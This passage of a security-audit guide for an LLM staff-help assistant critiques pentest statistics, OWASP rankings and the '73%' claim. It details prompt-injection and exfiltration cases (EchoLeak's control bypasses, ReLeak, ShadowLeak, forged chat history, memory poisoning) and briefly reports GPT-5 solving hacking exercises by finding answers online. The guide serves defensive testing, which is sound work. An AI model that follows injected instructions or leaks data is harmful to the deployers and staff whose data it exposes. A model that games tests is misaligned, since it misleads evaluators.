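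Grader errors can also distort comparisons before and after a fix. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have the same true rate of 50%, and the grader is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are 60% and 46% because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on each system. If a fix changes how the assistant words its answers, the measured rate may fall even though attacks succeed as often as before, so the auditors should label a new sample after the fix.

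### Reading a comparison of agent frameworks

In *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI* (December 2025), Nguyen and Husain attacked a mock university information system made up of seven agents. They built the system in two frameworks for coordinating agents, AutoGen and CrewAI, and tried 13 attack scenarios with five models in each framework, for a total of 130 cases. They apparently ran each case once, since their results grid has one mark per case and they mention no repeats, temperature or confidence intervals.

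Amazon's Nova Pro had the highest refusal rate, 46.2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2 had the lowest, 38.5%. Higher is better here, so misreading these figures as attack success rates would reverse the ranking. Each model faced 26 cases, of which Nova Pro refused 12 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2 each refused 10. The Wilson intervals for these rates, 29% to 65% and 22% to 57%, overlap so much that the ranking means very little.

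Two of Grok 2's results are also doubtful. On CrewAI it made up a web page for an internal address that didn't exist, and a "secret" that decoded to "Hello world!". Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that such fabrications are hard to classify, but they counted both as successful attacks in their grid. If they had counted them as refusals, Grok 2 would have tied with Nova Pro for first place.

The gap between the frameworks looks less like chance, but differences in the wording of the attacks could explain much of it. Agents refused in 34 of 65 cases on AutoGen and 20 of 65 on CrewAI. In the grid, the attack succeeded only on CrewAI in 14 cases and only on AutoGen in none, a pattern that chance would rarely produce. But the appendix shows that just two of the 13 attacks had the same wording in both frameworks. Those two succeeded in five of ten cases on AutoGen and seven of ten on CrewAI, and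 both extra successes were with Nova Pro.

The models are also too old for the ranking to help anyone choose one in late 2026. The version labels of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Grok 2 date from August to December 2024. The attack prompts are more useful because Nguyen and Husain published them, so a tester can adapt them to a current system and run each one many times.

### What another tester needs

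For every trial, including the failures, the tester keeps the same evidence as for a single test case, such as the date, model version and full transcript. To make the count repeatable, the tester also records the temperature and other settings, the verdict, the grader's version and instructions, and any human label.

Auditors need to record each trial as well as the totals. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers often cannot correct a flawed comparison afterwards unless they logged their data in great detail. With a record of each trial, another tester can use a different denominator, group the results by ticket or replace the grader.

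Transcripts also reveal successes that happened for the wrong reason. When CAISI reviewed a set of hacking exercises, it found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved the exercise by finding the answer online. Judged by score alone, these would have counted as ordinary successes.

A tester who repeats the 300 trials with the original tickets should expect a similar success rate, but not necessarily exactly 12 successes again. Twenty would be compatible with the first result. Sixty would mean something had changed, and the tester would start by comparing the recorded versions and settings.

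## Which flaws are reported most often

Testers usually label their findings with the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list of risks to applications built on large language models (LLMs). OWASP published the current edition on 3 August 2026. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by Invicti, a company that sells security scanners, compares the current ranks with those in the 2025 edition.

| 2026 rank | 2025 rank | Label | Plain meaning |
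|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Text makes the model act in ways the deployer did not intend |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The system reveals confidential data to someone with no right to it |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The system has more tools, rights or freedom to act than its job requires |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | A model, dataset or software package from outside is faulty or malicious |
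| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts the data that shapes the model's behaviour |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Requests use so much computing power that the service stalls or the bill soars |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | False but believable output leads to a bad decision or action |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | Users can extract the system prompt, tool descriptions or other hidden text |
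| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The search index behind retrieval has flaws |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | The application passes the model's output to a browser, database or terminal unchecked |

In December 2025, OWASP released a separate list for agents that adds risks such as goal hijacking and rogue agents, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

Each finding should include the edition as well as the number. "LLM03" meant supply chain risks in 2025 but now means excessive agency, so a company that compares two years' reports by number alone would be comparing different flaws.

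### Counts from penetration tests

Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests, appears to have published the largest set of flaw counts by type. The table combines the 2024 results in Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025) with the 2026 results in Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse*. The last column is apparently the share of each type that Cobalt rated high or critical. Some labels come from older OWASP editions, such as insecure output handling, which is now called improper output handling.

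| Type of finding | Share of findings, 2024 tests | Share of findings, 2026 data | Rated high risk, 2026 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 19.4% | Not given | Not given |
| Insecure output handling | 14.5% | 10.2% | 24.4% |
| Prompt injection | 11.5% | 37.6% | 34.4% |
| Stored cross-site scripting | 9.7% | Not given | Not given |
| Model denial of service | 5.5% | Not given | Not given |
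| Sensitive information disclosure | 4.2% | 6.2% | 28% |
| Overreliance | 2.4% | Not given | Not given |
| Excessive agency | Not given | 4% | 37.5% |
| Insecure plugin design and model theft | Not given | 0.5% | 50% |

In 2024, SQL injection was the most common finding in tests that customers had bought for their AI applications. Together with stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker saves a script on a page and it runs in other visitors' browsers, it made up 29% of findings. Both are conventional web flaws, and SQL injection predates chatbots by decades.

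Neither publication gives the number of findings behind the percentages. The 2025 report draws on more than 16,000 penetration tests of all kinds since 2017 and does not specify how many were of LLM applications. Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, the press release for the 2026 report, gives a total of 2,700 organisations across all kinds of test. It says that the Cyentia Institute analysed the data independently, but Cobalt's own testers found and labelled the flaws.

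The percentages set a lower limit on the number of findings, because a small total can produce only certain fractions. If each finding has one label and Cobalt rounded correctly, the smallest total that fits all seven shares for 2024 is 165 findings, 19 of them prompt injections. The 2026 shares and severity figures require at least 402 findings. The actual totals could be larger.

If the 2026 total is 402, some of the severity figures are based on very few findings. The 50% for insecure plugin design and model theft, which Cobalt calls rare but catastrophic, would be one finding out of two. The 37.5% for excessive agency would be six out of 16, with a 95% confidence interval from 18% to 61%. This interval is too wide to show whether excessive agency is usually more serious than prompt injection.

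### Why the two years are hard to compare

Prompt injection rose from 11.5% of findings in 2024 to 37.6% in the 2026 article, but Cobalt may have left ordinary web flaws out of the 2026 count. The article gives no share for any such flaw, and about two-fifths of its findings belong to types it doesn't name. If Cobalt did leave web flaws out, the fair comparison is with prompt injection's share of the LLM-specific findings in 2024, which was between 16% and 30%, depending on what the unnamed findings were. The rise would then be much smaller.

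Testers may also have started to look harder for prompt injection, or customers may have submitted more agents and fewer simple chatbots. Cobalt's figures don't separate these explanations from a real change in how often applications have the flaw.

Labels add more uncertainty because one attack can fit several of them. In an example from the 2025 report, testers used prompt injection to extract personal data and part of the database's structure from a fintech company's fraud detection system. Cobalt tagged the case as both prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure. A count that allows one label per finding would omit one of them. If a model's answer carries a script into a web page, one tester might record insecure output handling and another cross-site scripting.

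Flaws with the same label can also differ greatly in how much harm they do. In Cobalt's other example of prompt injection, testers persuaded an AI tutor for students to discuss human reproduction, which was inappropriate for its audience. That is a problem for the tutor's owner, but a much less serious one than a leak of bank customers' data.

### What the severity figures show

Cobalt rated 32% of LLM findings high or critical in both its 2025 and 2026 reports, compared with 12% of findings across all its tests in the 2026 report. Cobalt argues that a share this steady can't be a first-year effect of new technology. However, the 2025 figure covers tests from 2022 to early 2025, and Cobalt doesn't state the period for the 2026 figure. If the 2026 data include those earlier tests, the same findings are counted in both figures, which would tend to keep the share steady.

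A system can have a higher share of serious findings but fewer of them in total. Suppose a test of an AI assistant produces 10 findings, three of them serious, and a test of an old web shop produces 50, six of them serious. The assistant's share is 30% and the shop's is 12%, yet the shop has twice as many serious flaws. Testers may also report fewer minor flaws in AI applications because they have had less time to catalogue them.

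For the same reason, the share of applications vulnerable to prompt injection may differ from 37.6%. One badly built assistant could contribute ten findings, while an application with no findings isn't counted. Readers could estimate how common the flaw is if Cobalt published the number of applications tested and the number with at least one prompt injection finding.

The applications aren't a random sample either, since their owners chose to pay for a test. In Cobalt's survey of 450 security leaders and practitioners in early 2025, only 66% said their organisations regularly assessed the security of their generative AI products. The untested products could well be less secure. But some customers may order a test because they already suspect a problem.

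Penetration tests also miss harm that doesn't come from a flaw in the tested application. In the survey for the 2026 report, 19% of respondents said their organisation had experienced an LLM security incident in the past year. Another 18% were unsure and 19% preferred not to answer, so the true share among respondents could be from 19% to 56%. Employees' unapproved use of AI tools, which a test of the approved assistant would not have found, caused 44% of the confirmed incidents.

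### Bug bounties

Valid reports of prompt injection rose 540% in one year, according to a 2025 HackerOne report cited in PurpleSec's *How LLMs Are Being Exploited*. HackerOne runs bug bounty programmes, which pay outside researchers for valid reports of flaws, usually in live products.

That is 6.4 times as many reports, but PurpleSec doesn't give the starting number, so the increase could be from 10 to 64 or from 1,000 to 6,400. The count also goes up when more companies open their AI products to researchers or offer larger rewards, even if the products are no weaker. Still, both this figure and Cobalt's data indicate that people who look for prompt injection in real products keep finding it.

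### The public incident record

The largest collection of cases comes from OWASP's work on the 2026 list. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the project gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Its classifiers sorted the 6,639 that had enough detail. The incidents counted for a quarter of the ranking, and a vote by practitioners counted for the rest.

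Prompt injection ranked first in the vote but 12th by incidents. OWASP attributes the gap to security teams' work on defence, which leaves fewer successful attacks to record. Invicti goes further and says the low count means the defences are working. Cobalt's data makes that hard to believe, because prompt injection was the most common type of flaw it named in 2026.

A better explanation, from RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection* (2026), is that much of the record comes from sources such as CVE, the public register of software flaws, where an entry describes a specific flaw in a specific version of a product. A prompt injection often has no faulty version and no patch, and the vendor may not agree that anything is broken. Some cases get a CVE number, including one against Microsoft 365 Copilot, but many probably go unrecorded.

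Supply chain attacks fit the register much more easily. In March 2026, for example, someone put a backdoor into LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks use to reach language models. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) reports that the backdoored package was available for three hours and was downloaded nearly 47,000 times. An entry for this incident could name the package and the exact period.

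Practitioners voted misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data, and it ended up seventh. Penetration tests are unlikely to reveal how common it is, because customers don't usually hire testers to check whether answers are true. Overreliance, the closest label in Cobalt's 2024 data, made up only 2.4% of findings. By contrast, most deployers in the Singapore pilot were concerned about inaccuracy.

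OWASP credits hundreds of experts with contributing to the list, but according to RockCyber, the expert ranking is based on a survey of roughly 29 practitioners. RockCyber measured the agreement between the survey and incident rankings with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.20, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the two rankings may agree moderately or not at all.

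RockCyber advises spending first on the risks that rank high in both the vote and the incidents, then adjusting for the organisation's own exposure. The two rankings are closest on excessive agency and sensitive information disclosure. For the staff-help assistant, that would mean restricting the email tool and correcting file permissions before buying another prompt filter. Both measures also limit what a successful prompt injection can do, so they are worthwhile whether prompt injection ranks first or 12th.

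### The 73% claim

Articles on AI security often repeat that OWASP found prompt injection in 73% of the deployments examined in security audits. PurpleSec attributes the figure to the 2025 Top 10, and Vectra AI's *Prompt injection explained* attributes it only to OWASP. Neither gives a page number, a sample size or the auditors' names.

Other versions of the claim contradict these. In March 2026, ENERGENAI, which sells an AI security analyst, credited the 73% to OWASP's 2026 list, five months before that list came out. SoftwareSeni's *Prompt injection in production* credits the figure to Cisco. Obsidian Security's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Agents* has almost the same sentence as PurpleSec about OWASP and audited deployments, but says prompt injection appears "consistently" and gives no percentage.

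The way OWASP compiles its rankings also counts against the claim. Steve Wilson, who co-chairs the project, told ReversingLabs that 2026 was the first year in three that the project had enough data to influence the ranking. The 2025 ranking was based on practitioners' judgement, not on audits of deployments. The figure can't be calculated from the 2026 incidents either, because they show what went wrong but not how many deployments were examined.

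OWASP could still have quoted another organisation's audits somewhere in its documents. An auditor should cite the 73% figure only after finding that passage and the audits behind it.

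## Prompt injection and leaks of data

A prompt injection can lead to anything from a silly answer to a stolen personnel file, depending on whose access rights the assistant is using when it reads the attacker's text and where its output can go. A count of prompt injection findings therefore doesn't show how much damage any one of them could do.

### How the attacker's text reaches the model

In a direct injection, the user is the attacker. An employee types an instruction that contradicts the staff-help assistant's system prompt. The coordinating code joins the two into one sequence, and the model may follow the employee's instruction. The employee gains little if every tool runs with the employee's own access rights, because those rights already open the same files, but gains much more if the tools share one powerful account. Manning's *Securing GenAI*, a publisher's summary of a book chapter,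 warns that such an account can give users access they should not have.

An indirect injection takes a longer route:

1. An outsider emails the help desk, and the message becomes a ticket.
2. The ticket sits in the database, perhaps for days, until an HR officer asks the assistant to summarise it.
3. The coordinating code puts the ticket's text into the same sequence as the system prompt and the officer's request.
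4. The model follows an instruction in the ticket and produces a call to the document search.
5. The application runs the search with the officer's rights and adds the results to the input.
6. The model puts those results into an email, a link or an image address, which carries them out of the company.

The assistant uses the officer's rights on behalf of the outsider, who never has them. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy. David C argues that developers can fix classical confused deputies but can only reduce the risk with a language model, because it is "inherently confusable".

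### Why a filter is weaker than a parameterised query

Suppose a web form looks up tickets by surname and pastes whatever the user types into a database command. A well-placed quotation mark can end the surname and turn the rest of the text into a new command. A parameterised query prevents this because the code sends the command and the surname separately, and the database interprets the command before filling in the surname. The programmer doesn't have to foresee any particular attack.

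A language model does not interpret its instructions in a separate step before it sees the data, so developers often resort to filters. David C is particularly wary of filters that block known attack phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

Help-desk tickets are especially hard to filter for prompt injection because nearly every legitimate ticket asks somebody to do something. A filter that removed all instructions would also remove these requests.

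Some vendors claim their filters catch 95% of attacks. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term prompt injection, calls 95% a failing grade in web security. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of passing the filter, an outsider who sent 20 differently worded tickets would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95^20).

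David C cites a design rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes someone's text, its permissions should drop to that person's. The auditors can use this rule as a check. The staff-help assistant can currently search HR files and send email while it summarises an outsider's ticket. Under the rule, it should lose both permissions during that task because the outsider has neither.

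### Three conditions for a leak

According to Willison, an attacker can easily steal data from a system that has access to private data, reads untrusted text and can send data out. The staff-help assistant meets each of these three conditions in more than one way.

| Condition | Obvious case | Easily missed case |
|---|---|---|
| Access to private data | HR files and shared drives that the user can open | Anything the user pasted earlier in the conversation |
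| Exposure to untrusted text | Tickets from anyone who emails the help desk | IT guides and shared folders that insiders can edit |
| A way to send data out | The email tool | Replies to tickets; links and images on the chat page |

Links and images can leak data because a web address can contain any text. If the model writes a salary into the address of an image on the attacker's server, the browser sends that address to the server when it tries to load the image, even if the image doesn't exist. The attacker can then read the salary in the server's log. A link works the same way, except that the user has to click it.

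The data only has to reach a place the attacker can read. An outsider needs a mailbox or a web server, but a dishonest employee could use a ticket or a shared folder. Blocking email to outside addresses would therefore stop only some thefts.

Willison lists 14 products in which he saw this kind of leak between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Amazon Q. Vendors usually responded by blocking the channel through which the data leaked. The model could still follow an attacker's instructions, so data could leak again through another channel.

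PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an indirect injection against Rovo, an AI agent from the software company Atlassian. The injection sent Jira tickets and internal Confluence documents to an attacker without a click from the user. The staff-help assistant can read similar data. The attack also bypassed a setting that organisations use to control Rovo's web searches. PromptArmor, a security vendor, itself demonstrated the leak, so the case shows only that the attack was possible.

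The three conditions apply only to data theft. An injected instruction can still make the assistant give employees a fraudulent address for changing their bank details, even if no data can leave the company.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at the start-up Aim Security found that an outsider could use it to steal data by sending an employee an email. They named the attack EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

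To send the EchoLeak email, an outsider needed only the address of an employee who used Copilot. The attack required no account or malware, and the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The usual label, "zero-click", can mislead, because in the threat model in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) the employee must at some point ask Copilot a question that causes it to retrieve the email.

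*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how Ravia's team made a hostile email more likely to be retrieved. The team wrote a long email with sections on many subjects, such as onboarding and leave of absence, which employees also ask the staff-help assistant about. They repeated the hostile instructions in each section, so a search system that splits documents into passages would have many chances to match one to a question.

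The attack got past four controls.

| Control | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Keep hostile text away from the model | The email read like instructions to the employee and never mentioned AI |
| Link removal | Delete outside links and images from the answer | It recognised one way of writing them and missed another |
| Browser rule on images | Load images only from approved addresses | An approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch an outside address on request |
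| Source references | Show which documents Copilot had used | The email asked the reader never to refer to it |

These failures stemmed from a missing boundary between the outsider's email and the company's data. Ravia calls this an LLM scope violation, in which text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. The attacker asked in the email for the most sensitive information available, and so didn't have to know what the company had. Anything in Copilot's input could leak, including the chat history and the files it had just retrieved.

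Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft attempted to fix the flaw in April 2025, discovered further problems in May, and took five months to complete the whole process. Reddy and Gujral date the final fix to May. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral mention that Microsoft now strips some links and images from outside content. It also reportedly lets customers keep outside messages out of Copilot's input in certain contexts, though answers may then omit relevant emails.

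Nobody has reported a real theft through EchoLeak. Microsoft said it had fixed the flaw before customers were affected, and Aim knew of no victims. On 14 June 2025, three days after the public disclosure, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none", according to GCVE (2025), a public database of software flaws. Outsiders can't fully check Microsoft's statement because much of the evidence would be in its own server records.

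The same database gives two severity scores out of 10 for the flaw, 9.3 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both scores are based on an attack that requires no account and no action by the user. Only Microsoft's score also accounts for the attack reaching beyond the vulnerable component and allowing some alteration of data.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection that caused a concrete data leak in a production system. That claim is too broad, since Willison lists earlier leaks. Ravia claims more narrowly that earlier attacks either required the user to point the chatbot at a malicious source or limited what an attacker could take, while EchoLeak had neither restriction.

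Ravia also writes that, to his team's knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. A company could have audited its configuration thoroughly and still been exposed. But it could have reduced the possible loss by correcting its file permissions, because Copilot could retrieve only what the employee could open.

### New ways out

In 2026 the same researchers, by then part of Cato Networks, found three more zero-click leaks in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which they called ReLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft's injection classifier again failed to stop the emails. The data left by three new routes:

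- Copilot put it in an image address, and Microsoft's search engine, Bing, fetched that address.
- Copilot created a file that contained a web address, and Microsoft's background software visited the address.
- Copilot ran code that sent the data out from an environment that was supposed to have no outside connection.

The researchers reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, and Microsoft fixed them between 17 September and 15 November. Cato knew of no affected customers. The second leak could happen after the chat had ended, so a tester who watches the outside server only during the chat could miss it.

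For the staff-help assistant, the auditors should list everything that visits web addresses for the assistant, such as the browser, a link preview or a document converter. The tester then tries to send the code word to a dummy web server through each one and watches the server's log for about a day afterwards.

An attacker can also hide the prompt in a link. In June 2026, Varonis' *SearchLeak* described an attack on Copilot's enterprise search that needed one click and combined prompt injection with two ordinary web flaws. The link led to a genuine microsoft.com address, so conventional link filters were unlikely to flag it, as The Next Web noted. If the staff-help assistant's chat page accepts a question in its web address, the auditors need to test that route too.

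A company's own monitoring may miss a leak from a hosted assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) discusses ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that worked when a user had connected the agent to Gmail. An email contained a hidden instruction for the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address that included their contents. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the company's security software on the user's computer might not record it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. The paper treats ShadowLeak as a demonstration, not as evidence of attacks on real victims.

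### Mandiant's banking chatbot

Prompt injections can arrive outside the latest message. *5 lessons from red teaming AI applications* (Daniels and Muneer, 2026) describes a test by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, of a banking chatbot that was not yet in production.

The application was vulnerable because its user side sent the chat history back to the server at each turn in a format that anyone could easily edit. Mandiant's testers intercepted the history and added false messages labelled as coming from the system. The model processed the altered history as genuine and disregarded its original instructions, which allowed the testers to make unauthorised changes to accounts. They also found an exposed programming interface that let them use SQL injection and take remote control of the database server.

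Daniels and Muneer don't say how many attempts the testers needed, which model the chatbot used or what they changed in the accounts. But a single success proves that the server accepted a history it should have checked. They call this tampering indirect prompt injection, although the attacker here is the user. Comparing reports therefore requires looking at the route of the attack as well as its label.

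To check the staff-help assistant for the same flaw, a tester holds a short conversation with it, intercepts the browser's next request and changes an earlier answer, such as the number of days of annual leave. The assistant fails if the altered answer appears in the model's logged input. The tester then repeats the test with a harmless message labelled as a system message.

Daniels and Muneer recommend a cryptographic signature, which lets the server detect changes to the conversation history. The signature doesn't protect against a hostile ticket that was part of the genuine conversation, so the indirect injection tests are still necessary.

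### Other leaks to test for

Many leaks happen without a clever prompt or a malicious user. The table gives a test for each common leak of this kind, using invented data and test accounts.

| Leak | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Search ignores permissions | Run the same search from accounts with different rights, then remove one account's access and search again | A passage from a file that the account cannot open |
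| Old files with overly broad permissions | From an ordinary account, ask about salaries, passwords and dismissals | A sensitive file that the owner never meant to share |
| Data crosses between users or customers | Put a code word in one account's chat, then ask the same questions from another account | The code word in the second account's answers or logged input |
| Stored memory | Plant a harmless instruction in one session and start a new one later; delete the memory and try again | The new session follows the instruction, or deleted text returns |
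| Secrets in the system prompt | Read the prompt and tool descriptions, and try any credentials on the copy | A working password or key |
| Personal data in logs | Ask about an invented employee's illness, then search every log | The illness appears where staff without access to the file can read it |

The first two leaks look the same to the employee who sees the file, but they have different causes. In the first, the search gave her access to a file that she could not have opened on the shared drive, so the developers must fix the search. In the second, the search correctly applied the folder's permissions, but those permissions were wrong and the folder's owner must correct them. Harang advises deployers to leave badly organised sources out of the index until someone has cleaned them up, and to use the assistant to find badly protected files.

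Data can reach another user only through something the application stores or mixes up, because the model retains nothing between requests. Harang suggests checking response caches, which save answers for reuse. Suppose the HR officer asks how many sick days she has taken, and the cache stores the answer under the wording of her question. The next employee who asks the same question could receive the officer's answer. The tester needs to send identical questions from different accounts, since a search for the code word alone might never trigger the cache. A firm that sells one assistant to several customers should run the same test between customers.

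An injected instruction stored in an assistant's memory can take effect later. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported on CoSnitch, a chain of flaws that let attackers use malicious links and poisoned memory to make Copilot leak sensitive data. Microsoft has fixed the flaws. A tester who clears the assistant's memory after every trial, as is sensible for most tests, would never find this kind of flaw, so testing memory requires a separate session without resets.

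A refusal can also reveal a secret. Harang gives the example of a company that blocks any mention of a confidential project. When a user asks about part of the project's name, the assistant says it can find nothing. When the user guesses the full name, it says it can't discuss the subject, which confirms that the project exists. To test for this leak, the tester compares the assistant's replies to the real name and to several invented ones. If only the real name produces a refusal, the filter has leaked it.

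Logs kept outside a company are harder to inspect. HD Moore, a researcher at the security firm Dragos, sent nearly two million requests to AI services between July and November 2026, each containing unique fake credentials or web addresses. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* reports signs of compromise at at least three providers that host models. In several cases, strangers tried to use the credentials within hours. Some test addresses received visits days later, even though Moore had chosen an option meant to prevent storage.

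Some of these leaks may come from routine logging by intermediaries, which pass requests on to a cheaper or available server. The experiment doesn't show that all providers leak, and the article gives no leak rate for any of them. The company with the staff-help assistant can use the same method on a small scale by putting a fake credential with no real access into a few test prompts and setting an alert for any attempt to use it. An alert would prove that someone had obtained the text, but the absence of one would be only weak evidence that nobody had.

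### When a disclosed system prompt matters

Testers often report getting an assistant to reveal its system prompt. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* describes an early example, in which Stanford student Kevin Liu got Microsoft's Bing Chat to disclose its instructions.

Many of these reports are arguably overrated. Harang tells developers not to expect their prompts to stay secret. If the staff-help assistant's prompt contains only instructions to be polite and answer questions about leave, an outsider gains nothing by reading it. Presenting the disclosure as a serious leak may distract the company from protecting the salary files.

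System prompts often contain information that attackers can use. A prompt may include a database password, or a rule such as "never show salaries to non-managers" that no software enforces. It may also name internal functions, like those that Microsoft's red team extracted and used in a chain attack.

How much a leaked system prompt matters depends on the prompt, so the auditors should judge the leak by what it lets an attacker do. They give the tester the full prompt at the start and see whether any of the five objectives becomes easier to reach. If the prompt contains a working password, the auditors should report the exposed password as the finding, and the company has to replace it and store the new one elsewhere. Hiding the prompt better would leave the same weakness for the next tester to find. The auditors also compare any extracted text with the real prompt, because a model can invent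 a convincing one.

The same scepticism doesn't extend to prompt injection as a whole. Willison complains that developers often confuse it with jailbreaking, and then ignore it because they don't care whether a chatbot says something embarrassing about its vendor. A company that rightly dismissed a report about a rude limerick could then wrongly dismiss a report that instructions in a ticket made the assistant email out a personnel file.

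## Excess permissions, weak isolation and ordinary software flaws

A successful prompt injection does most of its damage through the software around the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that OWASP advises organizations to expect such attacks to succeed eventually, and to limit what the model may do and what its output can reach. Deployers can set most of these limits even when another company provides the model.

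### Tools with more rights than they need

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes an assistant that only needs to summarise a user's incoming mail, but the developer has given it a plugin that can also send messages. A malicious email makes the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. A plugin that could only read mail would prevent the theft, as would a sign-in that granted read-only access or a rule that the user must review each message and press "send".

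The staff-help assistant has to send email, so the company can't remove its email tool. But the company can restrict the tool to employees' addresses and send outsiders a fixed acknowledgement that the model doesn't write.

The ticket tool only has to open new tickets, so its database account needs little more than the right to add records to one table. The auditors get the list of rights from the database rather than from the team, which may remember only the rights it meant to grant. They also list every tool the model can call, since a plugin the developers tried and dropped may still be available.

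Shared service accounts, which are used by programs rather than people, are a common source of excess permissions. If a document search tool signs in with a single account that can open everybody's files, only a filter in the code or an instruction in the system prompt stops a junior employee from seeing the directors' salaries. OWASP recommends that the system holding the files check every request against the user's own permissions. Shared accounts also make logs less useful, because the file server records the same name for every request.

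*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cybersecurity agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, illustrates the risk of excess permissions with a hypothetical procurement agent. The agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in its workflow inherits that access and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action.

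The agencies also warn against checking permissions only when a system starts. If the staff-help assistant stores the fact that an HR officer is allowed to open sickness records, it may keep retrieving them for her after she has moved to another department. To check for this, the tester removes the officer's access while her session is still open and repeats the request.

### Output that other software runs

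Even if a model has no access to a powerful tool, its output can cause harm when the application passes it unchecked to software that interprets it. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* describes several common cases.

| Where the output goes | What can go wrong | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | The browser runs a script contained in the answer | Encode the output so that the browser displays it as plain text |
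| Database query | Text meant as a value changes the command | Use parameterised queries |
| Command shell | The computer runs whatever the model wrote | Replace the shell with a function that does one task |
| File path | The application opens a file outside the intended folder | Build the path in code and check the result |
| Email template | A script or deceptive content reaches the recipient | Encode the text and restrict what the template accepts |

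Most of these fixes are much older than language models. They work whether the harmful text came from a prompt injection, a dishonest employee or a mistake by the model.

### A database flaw in the staff-help assistant

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to report a broken printer. The model calls the ticket tool with a title, and the tool's code pastes that title into a database command. This allows ordinary SQL injection, except that the attacker's text arrives through the model.

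The auditors can find the flaw by searching the code for database commands built by joining pieces of text. To confirm it, a tester on the isolated copy calls the ticket tool with the title "Printer won't start". The database treats the apostrophe as the end of the title, can't parse the remaining words, and returns an error. The tester calls the tool directly because the model might change the title to "Printer does not start", which would hide the flaw. The live system's logs may already contain the same error, triggered by employees filing ordinary tickets.

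An error shows that text can escape from its field, but not how much harm it can do. Still working on the copy, the tester checks whether a crafted title can read other records or change an invented ticket. This depends on the database software and the account's rights. The tester then repeats the attack from the help desk's mailbox. If an HR officer's request for a summary makes the model call the ticket tool with the crafted title, an outsider without an account can reach the ticket database, and the assistant has failed the fourth test objective.

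The main repair changes one line of code:

```python
# Before: the title becomes part of the command
db.execute("INSERT INTO tickets (title) VALUES ('" + title + "')")

# After: the database receives the title separately
db.execute("INSERT INTO tickets (title) VALUES (%s)", (title,))
```

Some database libraries use a different placeholder from `%s`. The developers make the same change for every other field and make the code reject any ticket category that isn't on a fixed list. The database administrator removes the account's rights to change and delete records, which limits the harm if another query has the same flaw. After the repair, the printer ticket should appear with its apostrophe intact, and the database should store the crafted title as harmless text. The tester also opens both tickets in the help desk's web page, because text that is harmless in a database may still run as a script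 in a browser.

Parameters don't stop an attacker from making the model open a false ticket in the proper format. They also can't protect a system in which the model writes the whole command, for example to answer a manager who asks how many laptops broke in March. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence insecure output handling* advises against running such commands directly and recommends strict query builders where possible. With a query builder, the model chooses from permitted fields and filters, and ordinary code writes the command. A read-only account that can open only the tables it needs limits any remaining damage.

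### IBM Research's test of a code-repair assistant

Some agents can run almost any program, unlike a database tool, which performs a few fixed operations. In 2025, a team at IBM Research ran penetration tests on two unnamed proprietary agent products. The team's paper, *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026), examines whether such products, built under stricter coding standards and formal reviews, have the same weaknesses as open-source agents.

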